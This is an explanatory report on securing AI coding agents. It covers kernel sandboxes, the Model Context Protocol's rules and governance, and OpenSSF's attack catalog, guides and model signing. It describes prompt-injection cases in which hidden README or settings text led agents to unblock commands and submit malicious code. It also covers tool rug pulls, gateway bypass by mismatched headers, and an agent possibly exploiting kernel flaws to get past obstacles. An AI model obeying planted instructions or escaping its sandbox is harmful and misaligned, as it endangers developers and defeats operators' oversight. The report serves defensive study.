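Landlock, seccomp and eBPF rules are all enforced by the same kernel that the agent's code runs on. If a malicious script exploits a flaw to take control of that kernel, it can bypass all three, along with any other rules the kernel enforces. Neither Sandlock nor ActPlane claims to protect against such flaws. This weakness has become more serious as AI models have got better at finding flaws in software, including kernels. An agent could eventually find one itself while trying to get around an obstacle.

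The rules can contain mistakes too. Salaün's guide lists a now-fixed flaw in Landlock that let a restricted program gain access to more files by moving folders in certain complicated setups.

gVisor and Kata Containers reduce the danger by keeping the agent away from the machine's own kernel, but they use more resources. Wang (2026) argues that Sandlock is cheap enough to confine every command separately. If an agent runs 50 commands, Sandlock adds about a quarter of a second in total, while starting a new Docker container for each would take around 13 seconds. This comparison flatters Sandlock somewhat, since an operator can start one container or virtual machine and use it for the whole task. The saving matters when each command should have different limits, as when only the installer needs the network.

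A separate kernel, such as gVisor's in Agent Sandbox, also doesn't stop a malicious package from uploading a key that it is allowed to read. Salaün makes the related point that virtual machines work well when the host shares little with them. But a coding agent on a laptop is useful because it can access the developer's files. For most developers using one this way, limits on each command are likely to prevent more harm than a second kernel, because stealing a readable key is much easier than breaking into a kernel.

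The balance is different on a server that runs code for many customers, because one kernel flaw could expose all of them and an attacker has more to gain from finding it. Anthropic's products roughly follow this pattern. According to Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, the company uses gVisor for its Claude.ai website, bubblewrap for Claude Code on a Linux laptop, and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent.

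An operator can also use both, running the whole task in a virtual machine and applying a Landlock ruleset to each command inside it. The ruleset would limit what a malicious script can read or change, and the virtual machine would protect everyone else if the script compromised the kernel. Since Landlock needs no administrator rights and adds almost no delay, a harness developer could turn it on by default even when the operator hasn't set up a virtual machine.

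## The Model Context Protocol and the Agentic AI Foundation

A sandbox confines the code an agent runs, but the coding agent's last step happens outside it, when a code-hosting service, at the agent's request, opens a review of the corrected code on the service's own machines. Many agents make such requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic created MCP in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have since adopted it, according to Tom's Hardware.

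Kernel and Kubernetes developers decide how their own software behaves, while MCP's maintainers also write rules for other people's software, including every harness and service that uses the protocol. The specification uses capitalized keywords: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY for an option. A product that ignores a MUST doesn't conform to the specification, but it may still work with everyone else's software.

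### One tool call, step by step

MCP connects a client to a server. The client is the part of the harness that sends the model's requests. The server is a program that offers tools, such as one that opens a code review or searches a database.

With a local connection, the client starts the server as another program on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), named after these channels, sets the rules for this connection. A local server usually has the same access to the machine as the client that started it. With a remote connection, the server runs elsewhere, often at another company, and each message travels as a web request to a single address.

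Suppose the code-hosting service runs a remote server. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the coding agent's request goes through five steps:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the input it expects.
2. The harness shows this list to the model. The model chooses the tool that opens a review and fills in the repository and the proposed change.
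3. The client sends the server a call with the tool's name and that input.
4. The server opens the review and returns the result. If the input was wrong, it returns an error message that the model can use to try again.
5. The client passes the result to the model, which chooses its next action.

Someone could check the agent's permission at almost every step, and also earlier, when a harness first starts a local server.

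| Moment | Possible check | Strength in the specification and its security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A user installs a local server with one click | The user sees the exact command and approves it | MUST |
| A user adds a local server by editing a settings file | The same | Left out |
| The client starts a local server | The client runs it in a sandbox | SHOULD |
| The server lists its tools | The server omits tools this caller may not use | MAY |
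| The model has chosen a tool | A person can refuse the call | SHOULD |
| The call reaches a remote server | The server asks for proof of who is calling | OPTIONAL |
| The server acts on the call | The server checks the input and the caller's access | MUST |
| The result comes back | The client checks it before the model reads it | SHOULD |

The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. For safety, it recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. But the same page also says that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A harness that lets an agent call tools without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the specification.

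Servers MUST "implement proper access controls", but the page doesn't define "proper". The login rules are weaker. "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations," according to the November 2025 specification from Model Context Protocol (2025). Remote servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the standard method, which is based on the OAuth login system. Local servers SHOULD NOT follow it and instead take passwords and keys from the settings the operating system gives them at startup. The changes listed for the next revision, in July 2026, don't change this rule, and WorkOS, which sells login software, still describes the same division between local and remote connections.

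A remote server that uses authorization has to meet firmer requirements. The client gets a token from a separate authorization server. The token is data that proves a user has granted the client access. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says a server MUST NOT accept a token unless the authorization server issued it specifically for that server. If the coding agent also uses a malicious weather service, that service can't use the token it receives to log in to the code host. The token still doesn't prove which agent is running, a problem that workload-identity projects such as SPIFFE address.

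Tokens also carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read the repository". The guidance recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. But if the server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the client requests every scope the server has published. The maintainers chose this because a general-purpose client can't be programmed with the meaning of every service's permissions, and they expect the user or the authorization server to narrow the request. A user who clicks "approve" without reading gives the coding agent every permission listed, perhaps including permission to merge its own change.

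The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a tool labeled harmless could delete files.

MCP offers limited help once a call has gone wrong. To cancel a call over a local connection, a client MUST send the server a cancellation message, and the server SHOULD stop as soon as practical. The protocol has no general command for undoing an action. If a remote connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request. If the code host had already opened the review, it may open a second one unless its developers wrote code to recognize duplicates. An agent could pay an invoice twice in the same way, as in Fussell's example.

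### Who controls the specification

Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Under MCP's published governance rules, the project belongs to a legal entity called "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC", and LF Projects must approve changes to the rules. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and generally publish code and specifications under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy and modify them.

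The technical hierarchy has three levels. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as the software kits for one programming language. Core maintainers steer the specification and can overrule maintainers by majority vote. Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve them.

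MCP's two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic and previously worked at Microsoft. Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS) became a core maintainer at the same time. The other core maintainers are Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey, Kurtis Van Gent and Paul Carleton.

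The governance page names these people without their employers because seats belong to individuals and none are reserved for companies. One reason given in SEP-932, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that set up this system, is to "prevent capture by any single organization". The rule keeps a company from buying a seat and lets maintainers keep their seats when they change jobs. But it does not reduce the influence of a company whose employees already hold the top positions. MCP's main governance document has no equivalent of CNCF's limit on committee members from related companies.

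Anyone can propose a change by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). When Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the process in July 2025, authors submitted SEPs as GitHub issues. They now submit each SEP as a file in a proposed change to the repository. A maintainer who supports the idea sponsors it and helps the author revise it. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and either lead maintainer can veto the result. The rules also call for a working implementation before a proposal becomes final.

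Companies that pay to join AAIF have other powers. The eight top-paying members each have a representative on the technical committee. The committee sets the requirements for new projects to join the foundation and reviews applications, in meetings that anyone can watch. The governing board set up seven working groups, including ones for "identity and trust" and "security and privacy", according to AAIF. If one of these groups wanted MCP to require a sandbox, it would have to write a SEP like anyone else.

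David Nalley of AWS became chair of the governing board in February 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also announced 97 new members. The foundation's board page lists April Kyle Nassi of Google as treasurer and Nick Cooper as a member. Cooper also votes on the specification, a position he holds as an individual.

The Linux Foundation advertises more influence for members than the rules guarantee. Its *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* says new members "can directly shape emerging standards". Members can do this by writing proposals and paying engineers to work on MCP, but a company can do both without joining.

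### The dispute over local servers

One month after the donation, on January 7, 2026, the security company OX Security contacted Anthropic about how MCP starts local servers. A client starts a server with a command that often comes from a settings file or a web form. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code developers use to build MCP products, run this command without checking whether it is safe. Outsiders who can influence the command through an application may be able to run their own programs on the application's machine.

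OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes several ways for this to happen. Some applications let strangers change the settings through a web page. Others filtered commands, but the researchers got around the filters. In some coding tools, a prompt injection could change the agent's settings, and in one, Windsurf, this required no action from the user. OX also submitted a malicious test server to eleven online directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. The researchers ran commands on six companies' live platforms.

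The attacks on live platforms are stronger evidence than OX's headline numbers. The 150 million downloads include repeat downloads by the same developers and their automated systems. OX found about 7,000 servers exposed to the internet and estimated that up to 200,000 were vulnerable in total, but an attacker still needs a way to influence the command on each one. OX also sells a product that detects this pattern, so it gains from publicity.

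Anthropic declined to change the design. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply to OX: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this account of Anthropic's position comes from OX. Anthropic did not answer VentureBeat's questions, and VentureBeat could attribute only the word "expected" directly to the company.

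Other developers mostly agreed with Anthropic, according to the replies flyingpenguin reproduces. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said application authors have to check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's developers did not consider the behavior a vulnerability, because the specification tells clients to start local servers this way. Cursor pointed out that a user has to accept a change to the settings file. Google called the behavior a known issue in Gemini CLI and did not plan to fix it soon.

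Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position. A malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the SDKs don't try to protect the client from it. The policy adds that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and operators who give a local server fewer privileges have to enforce that limit themselves. But the maintainers do accept private reports of flaws in the SDKs' own code, check whether other SDKs have the same flaw, and try to release the fixes together.

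### Safe by default, or safe if the developer checks

OX wanted the official SDKs to restrict which commands they run. They could accept only commands from a fixed list, or only those declared in advance in a manifest, a file that describes the server. The main argument for this is that the developers of thousands of applications are unlikely all to notice that an ordinary-looking settings form can start programs. A change to a few SDKs would reach most of these developers when they next update, including those who never read a security guide.

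The argument against filtering commands in the SDK is that local connections exist to start programs, and an SDK can't distinguish useful programs from harmful ones by name. Many developers distribute local servers as packages that a standard installer downloads and runs. Blocking that installer would break many legitimate servers, but if the SDK allowed it, an attacker could still use it to fetch a malicious package. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's strongest technical point is that filtering would either break the connection or move the attack to another layer. OX's results support this point, since its researchers got past lists of permitted commands in at least one product.

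This is a good reason to doubt that a list of commands would solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out another kind of stricter default. An SDK could start each local server in a sandbox, whatever the command, and require the developer to grant access to particular folders or network addresses. A malicious package would then still run but might not be able to read the user's SSH key. The maintainers' guidance already recommends that clients run local servers with "minimal default privileges".

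Such a default would be difficult to adopt. Linux, Windows and macOS have different sandboxing tools, and many people install local servers so that an agent can use their files. Existing servers would fail until someone listed the access each one needs. Kubernetes maintainers left seccomp off for similar reasons, but Codex shows that a harness developer can turn a sandbox on by default. These difficulties would probably be easier to manage in the harness than in an SDK, because the harness can ask the user which folders a server needs.

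For now, most of the work falls on application developers and operators. OX made more than 30 private reports to individual projects. Of the ten entries in its published table, three were patched, six had only been reported, and one carried a warning. OX told operators to keep these applications off the public internet, run them in a sandbox, install servers only from verified sources, and watch which tools their agents call.

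OX had asked Anthropic for a central fix, although MCP now belonged to a foundation. Anthropic's refusal mattered in practice because people from Anthropic have the final say on the specification. The AAIF board could not have ordered the change on its own. OX or anyone else could have formally proposed it, but they would have had to persuade the core maintainers and avoid a veto.

MCP's Security Interest Group, which anyone may join, now covers the isolation of local servers. Its members also discuss how a client can verify a server before starting it, and how to handle a server whose tools change after a user has approved it. According to Model Context Protocol, an interest group only studies problems and hands validated work to the responsible working group or proposal, which then has to produce the rule. OpenSSF's SAFE-MCP, a framework for analyzing attacks on MCP, is separate from this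 process.

### agentgateway: a checkpoint between agents and tools

Operators can use agentgateway without waiting for the specification to change. It is an open-source program that passes messages between agents and the services they use. AAIF accepted it in June 2026, and *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes it as the foundation's fourth project.

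An example from Learn Cloud Native (2026) uses a demonstration server with several tools, including one that repeats text and one that adds numbers. The operator writes a one-line rule that allows only the first:

`mcp.tool.name == "echo"`

The gateway applies this rule twice. When the agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway removes any that the rule doesn't allow, so the model never receives their descriptions. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the tool's name before forwarding the request. The second check is the actual security boundary, because without it an agent could call a hidden tool by name. For the coding agent, an operator could allow the tool that opens a review and block the one that merges a change, even if the agent's token permits both.

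This check doesn't depend on the model's behavior, and the operator can apply it to many agents without changing each harness. In a blog post, the Agentic AI Foundation explains that companies want this because developers "wired a dozen servers into their coding agents" before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask about them.

An agent can bypass the gateway if it has another route to the tool, such as a direct connection to the code host or a local server that its harness starts on the laptop. The operator therefore needs a network rule that blocks direct connections to remote services, and a separate limit on which local servers the harness may start. Even when a call goes through it, some of the gateway's rules check only the beginning of a long request, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that they can't reliably find a forbidden value that appears later.

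Before version 1.4.0, the gateway could continue an existing MCP session without checking that the new request was meant for the same server. As a result, a rule intended for one server might have been applied to a request that reached another.

If the MCP specification required every server to refuse calls without a valid token, the rule would protect anyone using a server that followed it, including people who had never heard of agentgateway. The gateway protects only operators who install it and write sensible policies, but it enforces those policies even when a tool's developer was careless. Since AAIF hosts both projects, people could mistake the gateway for part of MCP, though the specification doesn't require a gateway.

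### Security rules before and after the donation

The published revisions and proposals make it possible to compare the rules under Anthropic with those under AAIF.

| Date | Host | Change or rule |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Authorization is OPTIONAL |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | MCP servers leave the issuing of tokens to a separate authorization server |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Delimarsky proposes mandatory consent for one-click installation |
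| November 2025 | Anthropic | Authorization is still OPTIONAL; the project formalizes its governance |
| December 2025 | AAIF | Anthropic donates MCP |
| July 2026 | AAIF | The login rules become stricter; the changelog lists no new rule on starting local servers |

The March text of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) already has the same wording on optional authorization as the November version. Several of the main protections also came before the donation. Servers have had to reject tokens meant for other services since mid-2025, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*.

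The consent rule is the clearest case of a stricter default. Delimarsky (2025) noted in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that attackers could hide a harmful command behind an installation link. Visual Studio Code and Cursor had already added a dialog that showed users the command, and he proposed requiring one everywhere. He acknowledged that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning. His proposal became final with no sponsor or reference implementation listed, so the project doesn't always follow its usual process exactly.

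The first revision under AAIF, on July 28, 2026, made logging in safer. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients MUST NOT reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. If an authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client MUST check that this is the server it meant to contact. This makes it harder for a malicious service to trick a client into handing over access meant for another service. Both rules apply only when a client and server use authorization, which remains optional.

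The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a server could issue a session ID that the client repeated in later requests, and an attacker who stole it might take over the session. Each request now carries the information needed to process it. A server that has to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the client a reference number to include as ordinary input in later requests.

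Akamai, a company that sells network security, says this removes session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to build important protections themselves. In the shopping example, a carelessly written server might show the basket to anyone who sends its number. Under the guidance, servers MUST NOT treat possession of such a number as proof of identity and SHOULD tie each one to a particular user, but the developer still has to write that check.

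The revision also made gateways easier to use. Remote calls must now name the method and tool in their headers, the short labels at the top of a web request, so a gateway can read them without opening the full message. SecurityWeek reports Akamai's warning that attackers could bypass controls if the header and the message differ. A gateway might approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server runs a dangerous one named in the message. The specification defines an error for such mismatches, but the server has to detect them.

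There is little sign that neutral governance changed what an agent may do by default. The stricter login rules were an improvement, but they continued work that began under Anthropic. Delimarsky co-wrote the authorization rules, proposed the consent requirement and led the November 2025 release before he became a lead maintainer. The donation did not replace the people who make these decisions. The evidence is limited, though, because there has been only one revision in eight months. AAIF's contribution to agent permissions so far is mainly agentgateway, which operators have to install themselves.

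## OpenSSF's guidance and tools for agent security

Unlike MCP's maintainers, who can change the protocol, the AI/ML Security Working Group at OpenSSF doesn't control any of the software that agents run on. The group adopted its charter in March 2024, according to OpenSSF, and has since produced guides, a catalog of attacks on agents and a method for signing AI models. OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026), a one-page summary, also lists a subgroup on cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair software flaws automatically.

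These products differ in how much other people have to do before they protect anyone.

| Product | Form | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Guides on code assistants and on finding flaws with AI | Documents | A developer reads them and follows the advice |
| SAFE-MCP | A document with sample detection rules | A security team compares the catalog with its own systems and closes the gaps |
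| Model signing | A specification and tools | A publisher signs the model and the user checks the signature |
| Signature checks in a model library | A check that a platform can enforce | The platform rejects models without a valid signature |

Only the last of these would protect someone who has never heard of OpenSSF, and OpenSSF can't turn it on.

### How SAFE-MCP catalogs attacks

SAFE-MCP copies the structure of ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods from the American research organization MITRE. SAFE-MCP groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal, such as stealing passwords or sending data out. The mid-2026 version, OpenSSF's *SAF-MCP*, has 14 tactics and lists 86 techniques, though its stated total is 85.

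Several of these techniques could affect the coding agent that fixes a failing test. An attacker could hide instructions in the description of a tool (SAF-T1001) or use the agent's file tools to read SSH keys (SAF-T1502). They could send the developer so many harmless approval requests that the developer approves a dangerous one (SAF-T1403). If any of these attacks succeeds, the agent might submit malicious code to the repository (SAF-T2103).

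The numbers help people confirm that they mean the same attack. In its report on an April 2026 talk, OpenSSF (2026) explains that security teams can use them to check whether a system stops a specific, known threat. A company could ask a gateway's supplier which of the numbered attacks the gateway covers.

OpenSSF has renamed the catalog SAF-MCP, though the group's mailing list still uses the old name. Neither name is related to SAFE, the exchange for AI incident reports that participants in another alliance proposed in August 2026. The catalog is now one of two parts of a Secure Agentic Framework, and the other part covers Kubernetes.

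### A tool that changes after the user approves it

SAFE-MCP's *SAFE-T1201* describes an attack called a rug pull and rates it high severity. Someone publishes an MCP server with a useful tool, and users review and approve it. The tool works as promised for weeks or months. Then the publisher changes it to misuse the data it receives while still returning normal results. The security company ReversingLabs quotes researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani as saying that the MCP specification "allows this by design", because clients fetch a tool's definition from the server while the agent is running.

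The entry lists eight ways to prevent the attack and four ways to detect it. How well they work depends on what the publisher changes. If the tool's description or required input changes, the harness can compare it with the version the user approved and ask for approval again. If the publisher changes only the program on its own server, the definition stays the same, so the comparison doesn't detect the change. The entry also recommends signed tool definitions, which prevent outsiders from altering a tool, but a dishonest publisher can sign the malicious version too.

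Sandboxing and network limits are more dependable because they restrict a tool even if nobody notices that it has changed, but they work best for a local server. A remote server runs on the publisher's machines, so the operator can only limit what the agent sends to the server and what access it gets.

The entry also contains a sample detection rule, marked as experimental. The rule looks for changes such as new network connections, but only in tools that users approved more than 30 days ago and have run more than 100 times, so it would miss a tool that turned malicious after two weeks. The operator has to collect the logs the rule needs.

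At least one of the entry's dates must be wrong, because its last update is dated January 2025, three months before researchers are supposed to have first observed the attack. The same dates appear in material from a 2026 workshop at the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The mistake doesn't affect the advice, but it suggests that few people have checked the entry closely.

OpenSSF can't make clients ask for approval again when a tool changes. That would require changing each harness or MCP itself, whose Security Interest Group is already discussing the problem.

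### Who uses the catalog

OpenSSF intends SAFE-MCP for security teams, developers, compliance officers and red teams, which test their own organization's systems by attacking them. There appear to be no published figures on how many of them use it.

According to *SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025), the contributors hoped in September 2025 to turn the catalog into an industry-wide standard. In August 2026 OpenSSF (2026) was still "positioning" the wider framework as one. The framework's website, OpenSSF's *Secure Agentic Framework*, lists SAF-MCP's project status as "in progress". As a practical step toward a standard, the contributors have accepted new mitigations under a license written for specifications since June 2026. In August OpenSSF (2026) also advertised a workshop in which participants would find and fix threats in a vulnerable system.

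The website also links techniques to the EU AI Act and to security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Compliance officers may find these links useful, but the project's contributors made them, and no regulator appears to have cited SAFE-MCP.

### Instructions for AI code assistants

In August 2025, OpenSSF completed a guide to the security part of the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents. *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025) credits contributors from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat, among others.

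The guide from OpenSSF (2025) includes a long sample prompt that developers can copy. It tells the assistant to check user input, keep passwords out of code, choose well-known libraries and write tests for security-critical functions. The developer next asks the assistant to find problems in its answer, and then to correct them. OpenSSF warns against pasting the whole sample, because irrelevant rules make extra or incorrect code more likely. It also advises against telling the assistant that it is a security expert, because this often led to poor results in some experiments.

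These instructions are only requests to the model, and some are hard for a model to follow. For instance, the sample says not to add malicious or "hallucinated" dependencies. A hallucinated dependency is a package whose name the model made up, usually without giving any sign of having done so. An attacker can publish a real package under that name. The sample also tells the assistant to "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes "all simulated scans," but a simulated scan is only the model's guess at what a scanner would find. A real scanner can run when the agent submits its change and block the change if it finds a flaw.

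Instruction files also don't help much against planted instructions, because the model receives both as text. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), of Anthropic and IBM, writing on behalf of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describe a flaw in the coding tool Kilo Code. Instructions hidden in a README file could get the assistant to edit its own settings, allow commands the settings had blocked, and submit malicious code without asking the user. A rule in the instruction file might have made this less likely, but making the settings file read-only for the assistant would have prevented the first step.

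OpenSSF says its recommendations are based on expert opinion and published research, and it asks readers to experiment. One study it cites suggests that newer models can use security hints to write safer code, so the instructions probably help, though it is less clear how much this particular sample does. Red Hat points its readers to the guide, but Red Hat employees helped write it. There don't appear to be any figures on wider use or any coding tools that apply the sample by default.

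The guide mainly covers the code that an agent writes. Balter and Wheeler leave advice on running an assistant safely to a separate OpenSSF course.

### What a signature on a model proves

To sign a model, a publisher calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each file and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed list. If someone has altered a file, its hash won't match.

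A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed them. Srinivasan and Rao quote the caveat in CoSAI's own guidance that "signing addresses integrity, not safety". A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and a signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model, whether the model resists planted instructions, or what an agent that uses it will do.

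They describe two attacks in which this distinction matters. In the first, attackers registered the names of deleted accounts and uploaded malicious models under the original publishers' names. Some of these models then appeared in Google's and Microsoft's catalogs. A user who required the original publisher's signature could have rejected them.

In the second, attackers uploaded two models to Hugging Face in the pickle format, which can run code as soon as someone loads the file. They corrupted the files so that a security scanner returned errors instead of detecting the threat. If the attackers had signed the models, the signatures would have been valid. A file format that can't run code would have offered better protection, but according to Srinivasan and Rao, nearly 45% of models still use pickle.

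A signature helps establish who is responsible for a model. If a signed model contains malicious code, the user can tell which account or key signed it. This is much more useful when the signer is an established company than when it is a newly created account.

Model signing is also the only one of these products with some evidence of adoption. In spring 2026, Srinivasan and Rao could name only two sources that shipped signed models, Nvidia's NGC catalog and IBM's Granite models. Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub did not require signatures. CoSAI recommends that companies set up internal model libraries that verify signatures before employees can download anything. A small company without such a library would have to check each model itself. Hugging Face could protect many more people by requiring signatures by default, but it would first have to deal with the unsigned models it already hosts.

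### A guide to finding flaws with AI

On November 9, 2026, OpenSSF (2026) announced that it had joined MOSAIC, a group that coordinates AI security guidance. It also presented a new guide and a survey it had sponsored.

The guide is for developers who want to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. AI now reports flaws faster than many projects can handle them. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) also discusses this problem. In its October post about the guide, OpenSSF (2026) gives the example of Firefox, whose developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026.

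OpenSSF recommends separating the search for flaws from the step that confirms them, because an agent that does both together often dismisses real flaws. It also advises developers to run the search several times, since each run may find different flaws. It recommends that a person review every fix, because AI's fixes often treat only a symptom or break something else, and that developers add an automatic test for each fixed flaw to catch it if it returns.

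The advice on the agent itself covers several of the seven control functions. OpenSSF tells developers to run the agent in a sandbox with logging, require human approval for risky actions, and have a kill switch. These controls are especially important for an agent whose task is to find ways around security, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

OpenSSF avoided tying the guide to specific tools because tools change quickly. The advice should stay relevant for longer, but readers still have to choose and configure a sandbox, such as gVisor or one built on Landlock. A developer who finds this too difficult may run the agent on a laptop with whatever protection the harness provides.

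### The survey of security work

The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by Sam Boysel, reports on a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. In June, Linux Foundation Research publicly invited people to take part in its *AI Security Survey* (2026). OpenSSF, LF AI & Data (another Linux Foundation body) and the software company ActiveState sponsored the research.

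In the survey's best-known result, 58% of teams ship code faster than security reviews can keep up. Sixty percent of the organizations and projects reported that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, while 16% reported a decrease. Each additional package needs updates and may bring in further packages, which teams reviewed only about half the time.

OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), by ActiveState's chief executive, Abby Kearns, reports a survey in which 83% of practitioners were concerned about the extra maintenance and 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). Operators who delay updates for this reason will also be slow to receive any stricter defaults the updates include.

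Only 30% of teams had a dedicated group or role for AI threats. Of these, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. This doesn't prove that creating such a group or role speeds up fixes, since organizations that can afford one may also have more people to do the work. Kearns notes that the survey report describes the link between dedicated roles and feeling prepared as a correlation.

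The percentages are rough. If the 308 respondents were a random sample, the 58% figure would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. But the Linux Foundation invited people publicly, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. TFiR reports that Hilary Carter, who leads the foundation's research, has also warned that AI agents are gaming research surveys, though there is no sign that this happened here. The survey is decent evidence that many teams feel overwhelmed, but weaker evidence of how many. Its sponsorship is another reason for caution, since Kearns recommends getting packages from vetted sources and her company sells such a service.

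### Too many guides, or too few shared terms?

OpenSSF is one of several bodies that publish advice on the same attacks. CoSAI (2026) has its own classification of threats to MCP. The Cloud Security Alliance is also working on the protocol and has a page called *MCP Security*. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a list of ten MCP risks, which LatticeFlow AI includes in its directory of frameworks. MCP's Security Interest Group is also developing a threat model, according to Model Context Protocol.

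Model signing has the same problem. OpenSSF lists Model Signing v1.0 as its own work, while OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announces a CoSAI framework on the same subject. Even people who write about these projects confuse which group runs them. Wondrasek's article *SAFE-MCP*, which advises companies on adopting the catalog, credits it to CoSAI.

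Some of the people who write the guidance criticize this duplication. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says his students get different answers when they ask which framework to follow. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". None of these bodies can make an operator follow its advice, so another document may mostly give operators more to read. Srinivasan and Rao concede that CoSAI's guidance on coding tools is "principled rather than prescriptive".

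MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, is an attempt to fix this. Seven organizations, including OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI and CIS, founded it at a meeting in April 2026. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP project that convened the meeting, said the group's job was "not to build another framework". The members intended to agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and to share their plans. The OWASP project contributed a tool that links related terms and controls across standards. OpenSSF joined later that year, and lists a map of the participating initiatives as one of the group's main goals.

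Defining terms first helps because people can't test a requirement until they agree on what it means. Suppose a bank requires its suppliers to prevent "tool poisoning". One supplier might check only the descriptions of new tools, while another also checks for changes after approval. Both could say they comply, and the bank might not discover the difference until an attack. If the requirement referred to specific entries in a shared catalog, the bank could test each one.

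But there are reasons to doubt that coordination will lead to enforcement. CoSAI (2024) complained in its charter that developers faced a "patchwork of guidelines and standards", and two years later it helped found MOSAIC because of the same problem. MOSAIC has no power over what its members publish, let alone over operators, and its organizers deliberately kept its formal process to a minimum. It is less than a year old, though, so the lack of a finished standard isn't yet a sign of failure.

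Shared terms seem most useful for audits and contracts that cover many products, but the lack of them is a poor reason to delay a safer default. OpenAI turned on a sandbox in Codex without waiting for an industry definition of risk, and Hugging Face could require signatures on new models under the existing specification.

CIS may be the most useful member of MOSAIC in this respect, because it already writes rules that operators can check, such as the seccomp entry in its Kubernetes checklist. A similar entry for agents might require a sandbox for every local MCP server and explain how to verify that the sandbox is running. CIS couldn't force anyone to adopt the rule, but an auditor or a customer could ask for proof that a company follows it.

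## SPIFFE and TRACE: proving which agent ran and under what rules

When an auditor asks a company to prove that it limits its agents, the company usually provides its own logs, which often can't show who did what. Suppose the coding agent that fixes a failing test logs in to the code host with the developer's account. If it deletes the wrong branch, the log shows the developer's name. Some companies instead give agents a service account, an account for software. If five agents share one, the log doesn't show which of them acted or for whom. It probably doesn't show which limits applied at the time either, such as a rule against merging.

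SPIFFE, an open-source project hosted by CNCF, gives a program an identity that other programs can check. TRACE, an open-source project that joined the Linux Foundation in August 2026, defines a signed record of the software an agent ran and the rules it ran under.

### How a program gets a SPIFFE identity

SPIFFE's developers designed it for ordinary online services, which have to recognize each other across many machines. Companies often give each service a password or key for this, but someone has to deliver it safely, and anyone who copies it can pose as the service. With SPIFFE, a service starts without a secret, and other software identifies it by checking where and how it is running.

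The usual software for this is SPIRE, which has a central server and a helper program on each machine. For the coding agent, it works as follows:

1. An operator registers a name for the agent, such as `spiffe://company.example/agent/coding`, and lists the features that identify it, for example its Kubernetes namespace and service account.
2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
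3. The coding agent asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which pod that process belongs to.
4. If the pod matches the registration, the server signs a certificate that links the agent's name to a cryptographic key, and the helper passes it on.

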